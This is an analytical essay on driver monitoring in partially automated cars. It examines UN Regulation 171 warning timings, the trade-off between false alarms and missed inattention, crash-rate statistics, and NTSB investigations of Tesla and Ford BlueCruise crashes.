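A camera is much better at detecting inattention than at confirming attention. A driver who has looked at their lap for five seconds is certainly not watching the road, but one who has faced forward for that long may still not be paying attention to it.

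### Eighteen seconds at 120 km/h

The original text of Regulation 171 sets the latest moments at which a car must react when the driver looks away. At 120 km/h a car covers 33 metres every second:

| Time since looking away | Distance travelled | What the car must have done |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 167 m | Asked the driver to look at the road |
| 8 seconds | 267 m | Repeated the request more strongly, with sound or vibration |
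| 13 seconds | 433 m | Ordered the driver to take control immediately |
| 18 seconds | 600 m | Begun its response to an unavailable driver |

The final step brings the car to a safe stop. If it brakes at 4 m/s², the rate that Level 3 cars are designed not to exceed in the same situation, it travels another 139 metres. A driver who faints at the wheel could therefore travel almost three-quarters of a kilometre before the car stops.

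These are upper limits, and manufacturers can warn sooner or skip stages. While a warning is showing, the car must not start a lane change or any other manoeuvre.

When a driver lets go of the wheel, the car must normally ask them within 5 seconds to hold it again, but it can wait up to 10 if the camera confirms that they haven't looked away. The stronger request must follow within another 10 seconds, and the response to an unavailable driver 10 seconds after that. The sequence can therefore last 30 seconds, during which a car at 120 km/h travels a kilometre.

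This is still a large improvement on the old rules, under which the system switched itself off at the end of the sequence. IIHS noted that such designs leave nobody steering if the driver has collapsed.

#### When a short look back counts

To stop the sequence, the driver has to look back at the road or at another area that matters for driving, such as a mirror. The look must last as long as the situation requires, and at least 200 milliseconds. If 200 milliseconds were always enough, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and glance back for 0.2 without getting a warning, while watching the road for only 4% of the trip.

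The regulation requires manufacturers to have a strategy for repeated short looks away. The suggested options are to require a longer look back or to issue a warning straight away. The regulation sets no limit on the number of glances or the period over which they are counted, so two approved cars may treat the same driver quite differently.

The dashboard and instrument panel never count as areas that matter for driving. According to Mütze, ETSC proposed this rule because carmakers could otherwise exempt the touchscreen, where drivers also choose music and use apps. His reasoning is sound, but the rule doesn't suit dual monitoring well, because a driver who checks the display for too long counts as distracted even when supervising the system.

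Drivers who ignore the warnings eventually lose access to the system. The manufacturer must block it for the rest of the trip if poor engagement triggers the response to an unavailable driver more than once. A driver can therefore let the car begin one emergency stop and still switch the system back on. IIHS recommends a stricter rule that locks the driver out after the first such stop or after a set number of reminders.

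### Hands off, and lane changes the car decides on

The regulation's first revision, the 01 series of amendments, became binding on 26 September 2025, according to the United Nations (2025). It let drivers take their hands off the wheel, and let the car start lane changes itself while the driver's hands were on the wheel. ETSC's *UN working party cautious on driving features that blur the lines* (2025) reports that both features were to be limited to motorways, and that the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway and the UK had questioned their safety.

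UNECE's vehicle-rules forum adopted the 02 series in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). On motorways, the new rules let drivers combine hands-free driving with manoeuvres started by the car, so a car can decide to overtake and do it while the driver's hands are off the wheel. On other roads, including city streets, the car can start manoeuvres itself as long as the driver holds the wheel. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) described these permissions in January, when a UNECE working party endorsed the draft.

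The 02 series also strengthens driver monitoring and warnings, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), so a car approved under it may have to react sooner than the times in the table. The 01 series became binding six months after formal notification. If the 02 series takes as long, it will not apply before about the start of 2027.

In January, Norway welcomed the better monitoring but recorded a reservation about the rest. Its representative said that more hands-off driving, together with manoeuvres started by the system, may bring these cars too close to automated driving systems. China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each series added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems in the previous one, but did not say whether such evidence existed.

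A proposed supplement to the 01 series would extend hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h to "highway-like roads", according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The carmakers' association has proposed defining these as dual carriageways with a limit of at least 80 km/h and no level junctions, where the law doesn't ban pedestrians and cyclists. In May, Norway asked what safety benefit the proposal would bring, and China said the proposal didn't fit its road classes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026). The working party still sent the supplement forward for a vote in November 2026.

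Norway's worry seems justified. Hands-off driving removes one of the car's two checks on the driver, leaving only the camera. Hussain and colleagues found that it also slows the driver's response when the automated steering fails without warning. Better cameras can make up for the lost check, but they won't prevent the slower response unless they also lead drivers to keep their hands close to the wheel.

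### Is five seconds too long?

ETSC's main objection to the original text is that a driver can look away for five seconds before the car does anything. Mütze asked countries to cut the limit to 3.5 seconds, or preferably two. At 120 km/h, a car travels 167 metres in five seconds, 117 metres in 3.5 seconds and 67 metres in two.

Mütze's best argument compares Regulation 171 with the EU's own rules for distraction-warning systems, which apply to cars whether or not they steer themselves. Above 50 km/h, those systems must warn the driver after 3.5 seconds, and can add 1.5 seconds only in exceptional circumstances. Mütze reports that the drafters of Regulation 171 "simplified" this to five seconds in all circumstances. Drivers therefore get longer before a warning when the car is helping to steer, which is when they are more tempted to look away.

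But the EU rule isn't always stricter. Between 20 and 50 km/h it allows six seconds, whereas Regulation 171 applies its five-second limit at any speed above 10 km/h. Mütze thinks the EU limit should be stricter at lower speeds, because children and cyclists are on slower roads. The EU systems also only have to detect long looks towards the lap or feet, so they can miss a phone held at dashboard height. In 2026 the UN forum adopted a new regulation for distraction warnings, based on the EU rules, by 35 votes to none (GlobalAutoRegs, *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*, 2026).

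Mütze's case for a two-second limit on each glance is weaker. It relies on the two-second figure from the 100-Car study, which measures total time looking away during manual driving, not the length of single glances. That figure supports adding up the time spent on short glances at least as much as it supports limiting each one.

The worked model of monitoring intervals gives rough estimates based on assumed reaction times. A driver who looked up every five seconds would respond too late to 60% of errors that allow six seconds. Looking up every 3.5 seconds would reduce the share to 21%, partly because the driver would need only 3.25 seconds to re-orient instead of 4. At two seconds, the share would be zero. Errors that leave less time would favour an even shorter limit.

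The argument for a longer limit is that warnings annoy drivers, who then start to ignore them. A driver may need three seconds to understand an unfamiliar symbol on the display, and a two-second limit would trigger a warning. Mütze replies that a display that takes more than two seconds to understand is badly designed. He is right, but drivers will still get the warnings until the display is fixed.

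A limit of 3.5 seconds looks easier to defend than one of five, because the EU had already accepted it for ordinary cars and a Level 2 driver has to watch the system as well as the road. How much the change would improve safety depends on how drivers respond to more frequent warnings.

### False alarms and missed inattention

Every monitor sometimes misses an inattentive driver and sometimes warns an attentive one. Making it more sensitive reduces the misses but increases the false warnings.

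Suppose that on a long trip a driver has 50 lapses of attention and 1,000 spells of proper supervision, each lasting a few seconds. The numbers below are invented, but they show how a more sensitive monitor can do worse:

| | Lenient monitor | Strict monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Lapses detected | 35 | 45 |
| Lapses missed | 15 | 5 |
| False alarms | 10 | 100 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 78% | 31% |
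| Share of alarms the driver heeds | 95% | 60% |
| Lapses that an alarm brings to an end | 33 | 27 |

The strict monitor has a false-alarm rate of only 10%, but two in three of its alarms are false because the driver is attentive most of the time, which leaves many more chances for false alarms than for correct ones. If the driver responds by heeding only 60% of its alarms, the strict monitor ends fewer lapses than the lenient one. It ends more only if the driver heeds at least 74%.

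The right balance between false alarms and missed lapses therefore depends on how people react to repeated false alarms. DiMatteo and colleagues criticise other researchers for usually treating the two kinds of mistake as equally bad without considering this reaction. They argue that if designers could find warnings that stay effective however often they occur, as they believe is possible for airline pilots, cars should accept many false alarms in order to miss fewer lapses. The argument is sound, but the condition is hard to meet. Pilots are trained professionals whose employers can insist that they respond, while car owners can buy a steering-wheel weight to fool a monitor that checks for hands on the wheel. ETSC notes that American drivers quickly learned to get round the previous generation of monitors.

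More accurate cameras can't remove all the false alarms, because drivers will consider some correct alarms false. Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020), in *Redesigning Today’s Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, point out that an alarm can be technically correct and still damage trust. A driver who looks at the scenery for five seconds on an empty motorway has broken the rule, but will probably think the alarm was unnecessary.

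Escalating warnings ease the trade-off between missing inattention and raising false alarms. The first stage can be sensitive because a small lamp lighting up by mistake is only a minor nuisance. IIHS recommends starting with a brief visual reminder, then quickly adding sound or vibration, then using all three together, and finally pulsing the brakes before the car stops. Braking by mistake at 120 km/h could frighten both the driver and the one behind, so the system needs to be much more certain before it reaches the later stages. Regulation 171 makes early warnings more irritating than they need to be, because the first request to look at the road normally has to include a sound or vibration as well as a visual signal.

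There is little evidence on whether warnings add to mental workload. Cabrall and colleagues suggest that messages from the monitor, especially confusing ones, could burden a driver who is already distracted and draw their eyes to the wrong place. They offer this as a reason to limit these messages, but their experiment did not test it separately. The concern is at least plausible for a written message on the instrument panel, which, unlike a vibration in the seat, draws the eyes towards an area that the UN rules class as irrelevant to driving.

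Warnings can also work as intended without preventing crashes, as the reminders did in the Volvo experiments.

### Ratings, recalls and rules outside the UN system

Regulation 171 doesn't apply in the United States or China. China's mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, GB 47955-2026, sets specific safety requirements for each of three types of system, which drive in a single lane, drive across several lanes, or follow a navigation route. Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) describes track tests, road trials, a document review, and rules on how the car communicates with the driver. The article gives no warning times, so there is little basis for calling the standard stricter or laxer than the UN's. China was following Regulation 171 closely while it wrote the standard.

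The United States has no federal rule on how soon a Level 2 car must warn an inattentive driver. Pressure on carmakers comes instead from ratings and recalls. IIHS published its first safeguard ratings in March 2024, assessing whether systems monitor both gaze and hands, how their warnings escalate, and what they do if the driver never responds. Of 14 systems, it rated none good, one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The ratings have no legal force, but they embarrass carmakers into fixing problems, as IIHS crash tests have long done.

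Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing organisation, began grading assisted driving in 2020. It scores how much the car helps and how well it keeps the driver engaged. The lower of the two scores counts towards the grade, which is a good principle because a more capable system needs better driver monitoring. In the first round, a Tesla Model 3 scored 87 out of 100 for assistance but only 36 for engagement, and received a grade of "Moderate".

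Euro NCAP's safety ratings have also covered driver monitoring in ordinary driving since 2023. They reward cars that warn the driver when short glances away add up to ten seconds in any thirty. Regulation 171 leaves this kind of threshold to the manufacturer.

The main test of recalls as a way to improve monitoring came in December 2023, when Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because NHTSA had concluded that Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla's software update added more prominent warnings and a suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to stay attentive. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, partly because cars that had received it were still crashing. Owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it, which made it weak because the drivers most likely to switch it off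 are those who need it.

Tesla has since moved towards looser checks in some conditions. Its early monitoring relied on steering torque, and it later made more use of a cabin camera. In December 2025 Elon Musk, the chief executive, said that the latest version of Full Self-Driving (Supervised) would let drivers text at the wheel, depending on the surrounding traffic. Texting while driving is illegal in nearly every US state, and the driver of a Level 2 car remains responsible for it. If the car gives no warning while they text, many owners will assume that texting is allowed.

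### Letting the traffic set the limit

The idea behind Tesla's change has some merit. Looking away for five seconds on an empty road is less dangerous than looking away for two seconds at a busy merge, so a monitor that accounted for traffic could give fewer needless warnings.

Cabrall and colleagues tested a version of this with 91 university students in a desktop driving simulator. They reversed the usual roles, so the person drove and the car took over only when the person was distracted. One design took control whenever the driver had looked away from the road for too long. The other also required a hazard, such as the car being on course to leave the road within roughly one second or hit something within five. Some participants could see when the backup was active, while others thought they were driving an ordinary car. Other groups supervised a Level 2 system, with or without a hand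 on the wheel, or drove without any help.

Each drive lasted under three minutes, and everyone also did a memory task on a laptop to one side. Two obstacles appeared, a fallen tree and then a stalled motorcycle, which the Level 2 system was programmed to drive into.

The supervisors spent more time looking away, and failed to respond to the obstacles more often, than people who drove with or without the backup. Supervisors with a hand on the wheel responded better than those without. The design that took traffic into account reduced unnecessary interventions without making driving less safe, and people liked it about as much as automated driving. They disliked the design that reacted to their eyes alone. Hiding the backup's status had no appreciable drawback.

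The researchers intended to count a driver as distracted after 1.5 seconds of looking away, but a technical fault made the system wait three seconds, which makes the detailed results less reliable. The two designs can still be compared because both had the same fault, but the study doesn't show which time limit is best. Because the drive lasted less than three minutes, it also doesn't show how people behave once they have learned that the car will rescue them.

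The larger difficulty is applying this to Level 2. A monitor that relaxes when the car detects no danger depends on the same sensors that the driver is there to check. If the car has failed to detect a stationary lorry, it will treat the road as clear and let the driver go on texting. The backup design partly avoids this because the human is already driving. In a Level 2 car, it would be safer to use traffic only to shorten the time the driver may look away, with a fixed limit on empty roads and a shorter one at merges, roadworks and junctions.

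### Estimating what the driver is thinking

Other researchers want the car to estimate the driver's state of mind. Jeevanandam and Jain (2026), in *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, tracked trust in the automation, perceived risk, and mental workload in 20 people using a simulated Level 3 car. The route included construction zones where the car had to move into the opposite lane. Participants could switch the automation on or off, and when the car stopped at junctions, they rated all three states from 0 to 100.

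This method keeps a range of states that are consistent with everything observed so far and needs no assumptions about probabilities, whereas most earlier methods calculate how probable each state is. As a simplified example, suppose a driver's trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, is known to be between 0.5 and 0.7 and can change by at most 0.05 a second. Two seconds later it must be between 0.4 and 0.8. The driver then reports 0.75, and the method allows for an error of up to 0.1 in such reports, which gives a range of 0.65 to 0.85. Only values from 0.65 to 0.8 fit both ranges. Whether the driver is using the automation then can narrow the range further.

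The method was more accurate than a standard probabilistic method at predicting whether people would be using the automation 15 to 60 seconds later. For most participants, the estimates were also at least 75% consistent in testing, but that is less impressive because a wide enough range is consistent with almost anything.

A car with this information could give a Level 3 user who trusts it too much a longer warning before a takeover, or explain its actions more fully to someone struggling to follow them. But the method requires drivers to report their own state of mind, which is easy at a red light in a simulator and much harder on a motorway. The simulated car also never made a mistake, so the experiment couldn't test whether the drivers whose trust looked too high were the ones who would have missed an error.

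## Judging whether supervised automation is safe enough

Better monitoring might make drivers more attentive without making a Level 2 car safer than the same car driven by hand. A study of whether Level 2 improves safety has to compare drivers who supervise it with similar drivers who steer for themselves, on similar roads and in cars with the same brakes and warnings. The crash figures people usually quote don't make this comparison.

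### Why crash rates per mile mislead

People use Level 2 mainly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. That alone can make a harmful system look protective, as these invented figures show:

| Road | Miles by hand | Crashes by hand | Miles with Level 2 on | Crashes with Level 2 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 30 million | 15 | 90 million | 54 |
| Other roads | 70 million | 210 | 10 million | 36 |
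| All roads | 100 million | 225 | 100 million | 90 |

Crash rates are 20% higher with Level 2 on than with it off, both on motorways (0.6 crashes per million miles against 0.5) and on other roads (3.6 against 3.0). The overall crash rate is still 60% lower with Level 2 on, because drivers use it mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer. A fairer comparison applies the Level 2 rates to the miles that people drive by hand, 30 million on motorways and 70 million on other roads. This gives (30 × 0.6) + (70 × 3.6) = 270 crashes instead of 225.

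Level 2 driving differs from other driving in more than road type. Cars with Level 2 are newer than average, and their owners are less likely to be teenagers. Most of these cars also have automatic emergency braking, which works whether or not the car is steering itself. Anyone who compares them with all other cars therefore attributes the benefits of emergency braking and more experienced drivers to the automated steering. Drivers also switch the system off when conditions look difficult, so the riskiest miles tend to count as manual driving.

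Carmakers' safety claims can also assume that the driver is attentive. *Unsafe At Any Level*, an opinion article in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, reports that after a fatal crash in Florida in 2019, Tesla said drivers with Autopilot were safer than those without it "when used properly by an attentive driver". That condition excludes drivers who stop paying attention, and a safety comparison mainly needs to capture how often they do so.

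Drivers have covered a billion hands-free miles with BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system (Dnistran, *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*). Road deaths in the US average a little over one per 100 million miles, so a billion average miles would bring more than ten deaths. Ford had reported three fatal crashes involving Level 2 by the end of 2025. This apparently excellent record may overstate the system's safety, because hands-free BlueCruise works only on approved motorways, the crash count stops months before the mileage does, and Ford doesn't find out about every crash.

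### Which crashes reach the regulator

NHTSA requires carmakers to report serious crashes if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. These include crashes in which someone died or went to hospital, or an airbag deployed. The 30-second window means that a crash still counts if the system switched off just before impact. But carmakers can report only the crashes they know about.

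The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States but can't make rules, examined two fatal crashes in 2024 involving Ford's BlueCruise. According to its report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), Ford learned of one crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the other after a month, when investigators called. The data Ford's cars routinely sent the company did not include whether an airbag had deployed.

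Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes by December 2025, about 85% of the total, while nine other carmakers had reported fewer than ten each. Tesla's cars automatically send crash data to the company, and 83% of its reports began with that data. Tesla's market share can't explain the gap, because more than half of new 2023 cars from nine other large carmakers could also keep themselves centred in a lane. The NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes. Ranking carmakers by these totals would penalise Tesla for detecting more of its crashes than other carmakers do.

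The records also leave out much of the information needed to judge a crash. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes involving Teslas stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons the cars had stopped from the federal reports, so nobody outside the company and the regulator can tell whether the software or the drivers stopped them.

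### The same models with and without Level 2

IIHS avoided several of these problems in a 2024 study that the NTSB summarises. It compared Nissan Rogues from 2017–2019 and BMWs from 2013–2017 that had Level 2 with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking. After allowing for other factors, including headlight quality and visibility, IIHS found that the cars with Level 2 did not have lower crash rates and concluded that Level 2 is mainly a convenience.

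Comparing the total crashes of cars with and without the system keeps drivers from distorting the result by choosing where to switch it on, but it also dilutes any effect. If a tenth of a car's crashes would happen where the driver uses Level 2, a system that prevented half of those would reduce the car's total by only 5%. A study would need roughly 3,000 crashes in each group to distinguish that difference from chance.

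The study is good evidence against a large overall benefit, at least for the cars studied. It is weaker evidence against a moderate benefit on motorways, and it doesn't show how today's systems perform. The study found no benefit beyond that of emergency braking. This doesn't mean Level 2 is harmful, but a carmaker that wants to sell it as a safety feature has to show such a benefit.

### Mountain View, 2018

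Crash investigations can show how supervision failed, but they can't provide a rate. Walter Huang died on 23 March 2018 when his Tesla Model X hit a motorway barrier in Mountain View, California. Federal investigators reported in 2020 that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane, into the space where an exit splits from the motorway, and then accelerated. The car gave no collision warning and did not brake. Huang had probably been playing a game on his phone, and the car detected no hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the crash.

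*Unsafe At Any Level* quotes Tesla's response that the crash could only have happened if Huang was not paying attention, "despite the car providing multiple warnings to do so". Those warnings were reminders to hold the wheel, not alerts about the barrier, and the last came more than 15 minutes before the crash.

The investigators blamed the crash on Autopilot's limits and on Huang's distraction and overreliance on the system. They said that Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver had contributed. The error took several seconds to cause a crash, so a driver watching the road with both hands on the wheel could probably have corrected it, but the car could not reliably ensure that its driver was doing either.

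### Two BlueCruise crashes

Six years later, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary cars at night, eight days apart. Both were in hands-free mode, and neither the cars nor the drivers braked or steered away. The NTSB reconstructed both crashes from the cars' own data:

| | San Antonio, Texas | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 75 mph (limit 70) | 72 mph (limit 45, roadworks) |
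| What the driver was doing | Looking mostly at the navigation screen | Probably using a phone, after drinking |
| Longest possible view of the stopped car | About 12 seconds | About 5 seconds |
| Warnings to look at the road | 29 and 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| Monitor's rating in the last 5 seconds | Attentive, medium to high confidence | Attentive, high confidence |
| What the car detected | Unknown, because a recorder failed | A stationary vehicle, 0.4 seconds before impact |

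In the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the navigation screen for up to 1.6 seconds at a time and looked at the road for at most one of the last five seconds before impact. BlueCruise warned drivers after they had looked away for five seconds, but a forward glance of 0.2 seconds reset the timer. His last such glance came just before impact. In one laboratory study that the report cites, people who watched brief clips of road scenes missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1% of the scenes contained one. Such a short glance evidently does little to help drivers notice a hazard when they expect an empty road.

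The Philadelphia driver defeated the monitor differently. A camera image shows her facing forward, with what looks like a phone held up between her face and the road. The system recorded her gaze as on the windscreen for the full five seconds.

Neither driver could count on the car to brake for a stopped vehicle. Above 65 mph, the Ford's adaptive cruise control was designed to ignore a stationary vehicle that its sensors had not previously detected moving, because Ford wanted to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges. Hands-free mode nevertheless worked at up to 80 mph. Ford told investigators that it would not expect emergency braking to respond to a stationary vehicle at such speeds at night either. The owner's manual didn't mention the 65 mph cut-off, so an owner could have read all of it without learning that the driver was the only safeguard against hitting a stopped car on a fast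 road at night.

The NTSB found that both drivers failed to respond because they were distracted and relied too much on the automation, with alcohol also a cause in Philadelphia. It listed the San Antonio car's inability to detect the stopped vehicle as a contributing factor. In Philadelphia, the contributing factors were the driver's speed and a design that let her drive 27 mph over the limit with the system on. Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to KVIA, a Texas television station. That is compatible with the findings, since the NTSB's criticisms of BlueCruise were mostly about its design.

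The finding that both drivers had enough time is better supported for San Antonio than for Philadelphia. A driver at 72 mph who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard can stop in time only if a stationary car comes into view at least 3.5 seconds ahead. The San Antonio driver had a view of up to 12 seconds. In Philadelphia, another car swerved out of the lane ahead of the Ford, and the recorder covered only the last two seconds, so nobody knows when the stopped cars came into view. If they came into view less than 3.5 seconds before impact, even an alert, sober driver could not have stopped in time from 72 mph, though she might have swerved. At the speed limit, a view of about 2.8 seconds would have been enough, and the cars would have been in view for longer.

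All three people who died were outside the Fords, and the Fords' drivers had minor injuries. This makes it harder to defend Level 2 on the grounds that drivers choose the risk for themselves.

### Being switched on is not proof of cause

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver said that an automated driving system had been on, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026). Tesla replied that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, reaching 73 mph. Condon's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reported that the NTSB reached the same conclusion in July.

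A database that counts any crash within 30 seconds of Level 2 use could include both this crash and the one in Mountain View, where the automation steered towards the barrier. To decide whether automation caused a crash, investigators have to ask what would probably have happened without the automation. In Katy, the pedal data suggest that the driver's use of the pedals caused the crash. The Philadelphia case is harder to judge because, without automation, the drunk driver might well have crashed anyway while using her phone, or she might not have picked up the phone at all.

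The same caution applies to the reports that accumulated in 2026, which justify investigation but don't show how many of the reported deaths automation caused. According to Condon, in about a decade up to July, NHTSA opened 46 special investigations of crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance, and more than a dozen of those crashes were fatal. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified further deaths from federal records that were again partly redacted.

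A repeated pattern of crashes is more informative than the total number. In September, NHTSA began investigating openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners add to their cars, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). Both BlueCruise crashes also involved stopped vehicles, as did the track experiment in which drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at.

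In September, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, asked the US transport secretary to act on Tesla drivers who appeared to be asleep, as Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reported. He cited 43 videos that NBC News had found, 17 of them from 2026, and asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's monitoring with sunglasses, hats or a blocked camera. The videos can't show how common sleeping is, because people chose what to post, and some may be staged. But if even a few are real, the monitoring in those cars missed a kind of inattention that is relatively easy to detect.

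### Accepting Level 2 with strong monitoring

Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, accepts Level 2 automation if it meets strict requirements. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, he wants the car to monitor the driver's attention closely, help the driver stay attentive, and drive more cautiously when the driver is inattentive. He also wants the automation to be unavailable outside its operational design domain, because a driver can't be expected to judge when lane markings have become too faint for a camera.

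The BlueCruise crashes support this position because the monitoring failed in ways that engineers can fix. Adding up the San Antonio driver's short glances would have justified another warning. The NTSB asked Ford for a monitor that adds up such glances and can distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in the same line of sight. Limits on speed would also have helped. Hands-free driving could be restricted to 65 mph or below for as long as the cruise control ignores stationary vehicles above that speed.

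The carmakers' own version is much weaker. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Level 2 Driver Monitoring Principles* call for monitoring as standard equipment that drivers can't switch off, with escalating warnings. But the first warning need only come within "a reasonable amount of time", and cameras are only to be "further considered". The monitoring in the two crashed Fords appears to have met these principles.

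Even excellent monitoring wouldn't solve the problem that Victor and colleagues found on Volvo's test track, where more than a quarter of drivers who looked attentive still hit the obstacle. Better emergency braking could prevent some of these crashes or make them less severe. From September 2029, most new cars in the United States must be able to avoid a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night, and must at least begin to brake at up to 90 mph. The NTSB estimates that braking that only just meets the 62 mph requirement would have cut a 74 mph impact to about 39 mph. Such braking would make Level 2 safer, but it would help people driving by hand just as much, so it wouldn't be a reason to choose supervising over driving by hand.

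### Keeping drivers physically involved

If the benefit of Level 2 is mostly comfort, giving up some of it to keep people steering seems worthwhile. A driver already holding the wheel can respond sooner when the steering goes wrong, and experiments on hands-on driving and shared control support this. The Mountain View crash involved a steering failure of this kind. Hands-free designs remove this protection in return for a little more comfort.

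The evidence for physical involvement is much less favourable when the driver has to notice that the car isn't braking. Holding the wheel didn't prevent crashes on Volvo's track, and the Philadelphia driver had her arms resting on the wheel while she held the phone. Physical involvement is therefore worth requiring to guard against steering errors, but it can't replace attention to the road. A more thorough version of this requirement would have drivers control their own speed or steering all the time, with the car intervening only in emergencies. That would keep the crash-avoidance features, whose benefits are better established, and give up the features that IIHS found to be mainly a convenience.

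### Avoiding designs that need a human rescue

*Unsafe At Any Level* argues that the problem is leftover allocation, the practice of leaving people whatever engineers can't automate, which Bainbridge criticised. The article compares the driver to someone working on a job with a teammate who has the only instructions. That person may have to finish the job without notice and takes all the blame if it fails. Researchers have known since the 1950s that people are bad at monitoring for long periods, so the resulting crashes are foreseeable.

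This argument has an important advantage over the other two, because it explains why better automation may not solve the problem. Koopman gives the example of a car that stops at 999 stop signs and drives through the thousandth. A car that stopped at only half of them would be far worse, but its driver would be ready every time. Better automation reduces the number of errors and the chance that the driver will catch each one. The car and driver together become safer only if errors fall by a larger factor than the share the driver misses rises. If errors fall from 100 to 10 while the share missed rises from 5% to 80%, missed errors increase from 5 to 8. If errors fall to 1 and the driver still misses 80%, missed errors drop to 0.8.

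So the argument is strongest for systems that are good but not yet excellent, and it doesn't prove that supervision always makes things worse. Crash data haven't confirmed the most pessimistic version either, since the IIHS, according to the NTSB, found no benefit, rather than harm. The article's main comparison, with aviation, also supports a more moderate conclusion. Pilots still supervise automation in airliners, and flying is very safe, which the article attributes to decades of learning how people and automation work together. But pilots have training that car owners lack, and they usually have more time to respond.

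Applied strictly, this position would also rule out Level 3, because the user must still respond when asked. The case against Level 3 is weaker, because the car gives the user notice and, under UN rules, stops itself if the user doesn't respond. By this argument, the worst design is one that encourages the driver to relax but can fail without warning at motorway speed.

### When the driver could not have intervened

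Carmakers usually point out that the driver agreed to supervise. That is a fair answer only if an ordinary, attentive driver had time to act. If a car crosses a lane line in half a second, the system has failed regardless of where the driver was looking. Koopman treats sudden swerves, or braking too abrupt for an ordinary driver to correct, as design defects.

Most difficult cases lie in between, where an attentive driver could have acted but the design made inattention likely. *Unsafe At Any Level* describes a legal test under which a designer may be liable for an accident if scientists already knew of a systematic link between that kind of accident and a precaution the designer didn't take. Under such a test, a designer might be liable for letting a 0.2-second glance reset the warning timer. The driver can be at fault too. In 2025, a Miami jury assigned a third of the blame to Tesla and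 two-thirds to the driver for a 2019 Autopilot crash that killed a woman standing beside a parked car.

Whenever someone attributes a crash to inattention, Koopman proposes asking whether the car detected the inattention and whether it then did anything to reduce the risk. In the San Antonio crash, the car detected inattention twice in the last half-minute and sounded a chime each time, but continued at 75 mph. It classified the driver as attentive in the final five seconds.

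Answering these questions takes data that carmakers control. The NTSB says that without Ford's help, neither it nor the police could have established even that BlueCruise was on. The NTSB wants NHTSA to make carmakers record when Level 2 is active and what warnings it gives, but in 2025 NHTSA dropped a plan to consider such a rule. Since 2022, the European Union has required new models to have recorders that log the state of safety systems. Without such records, the driver's inattention may be the only failure anyone can prove.
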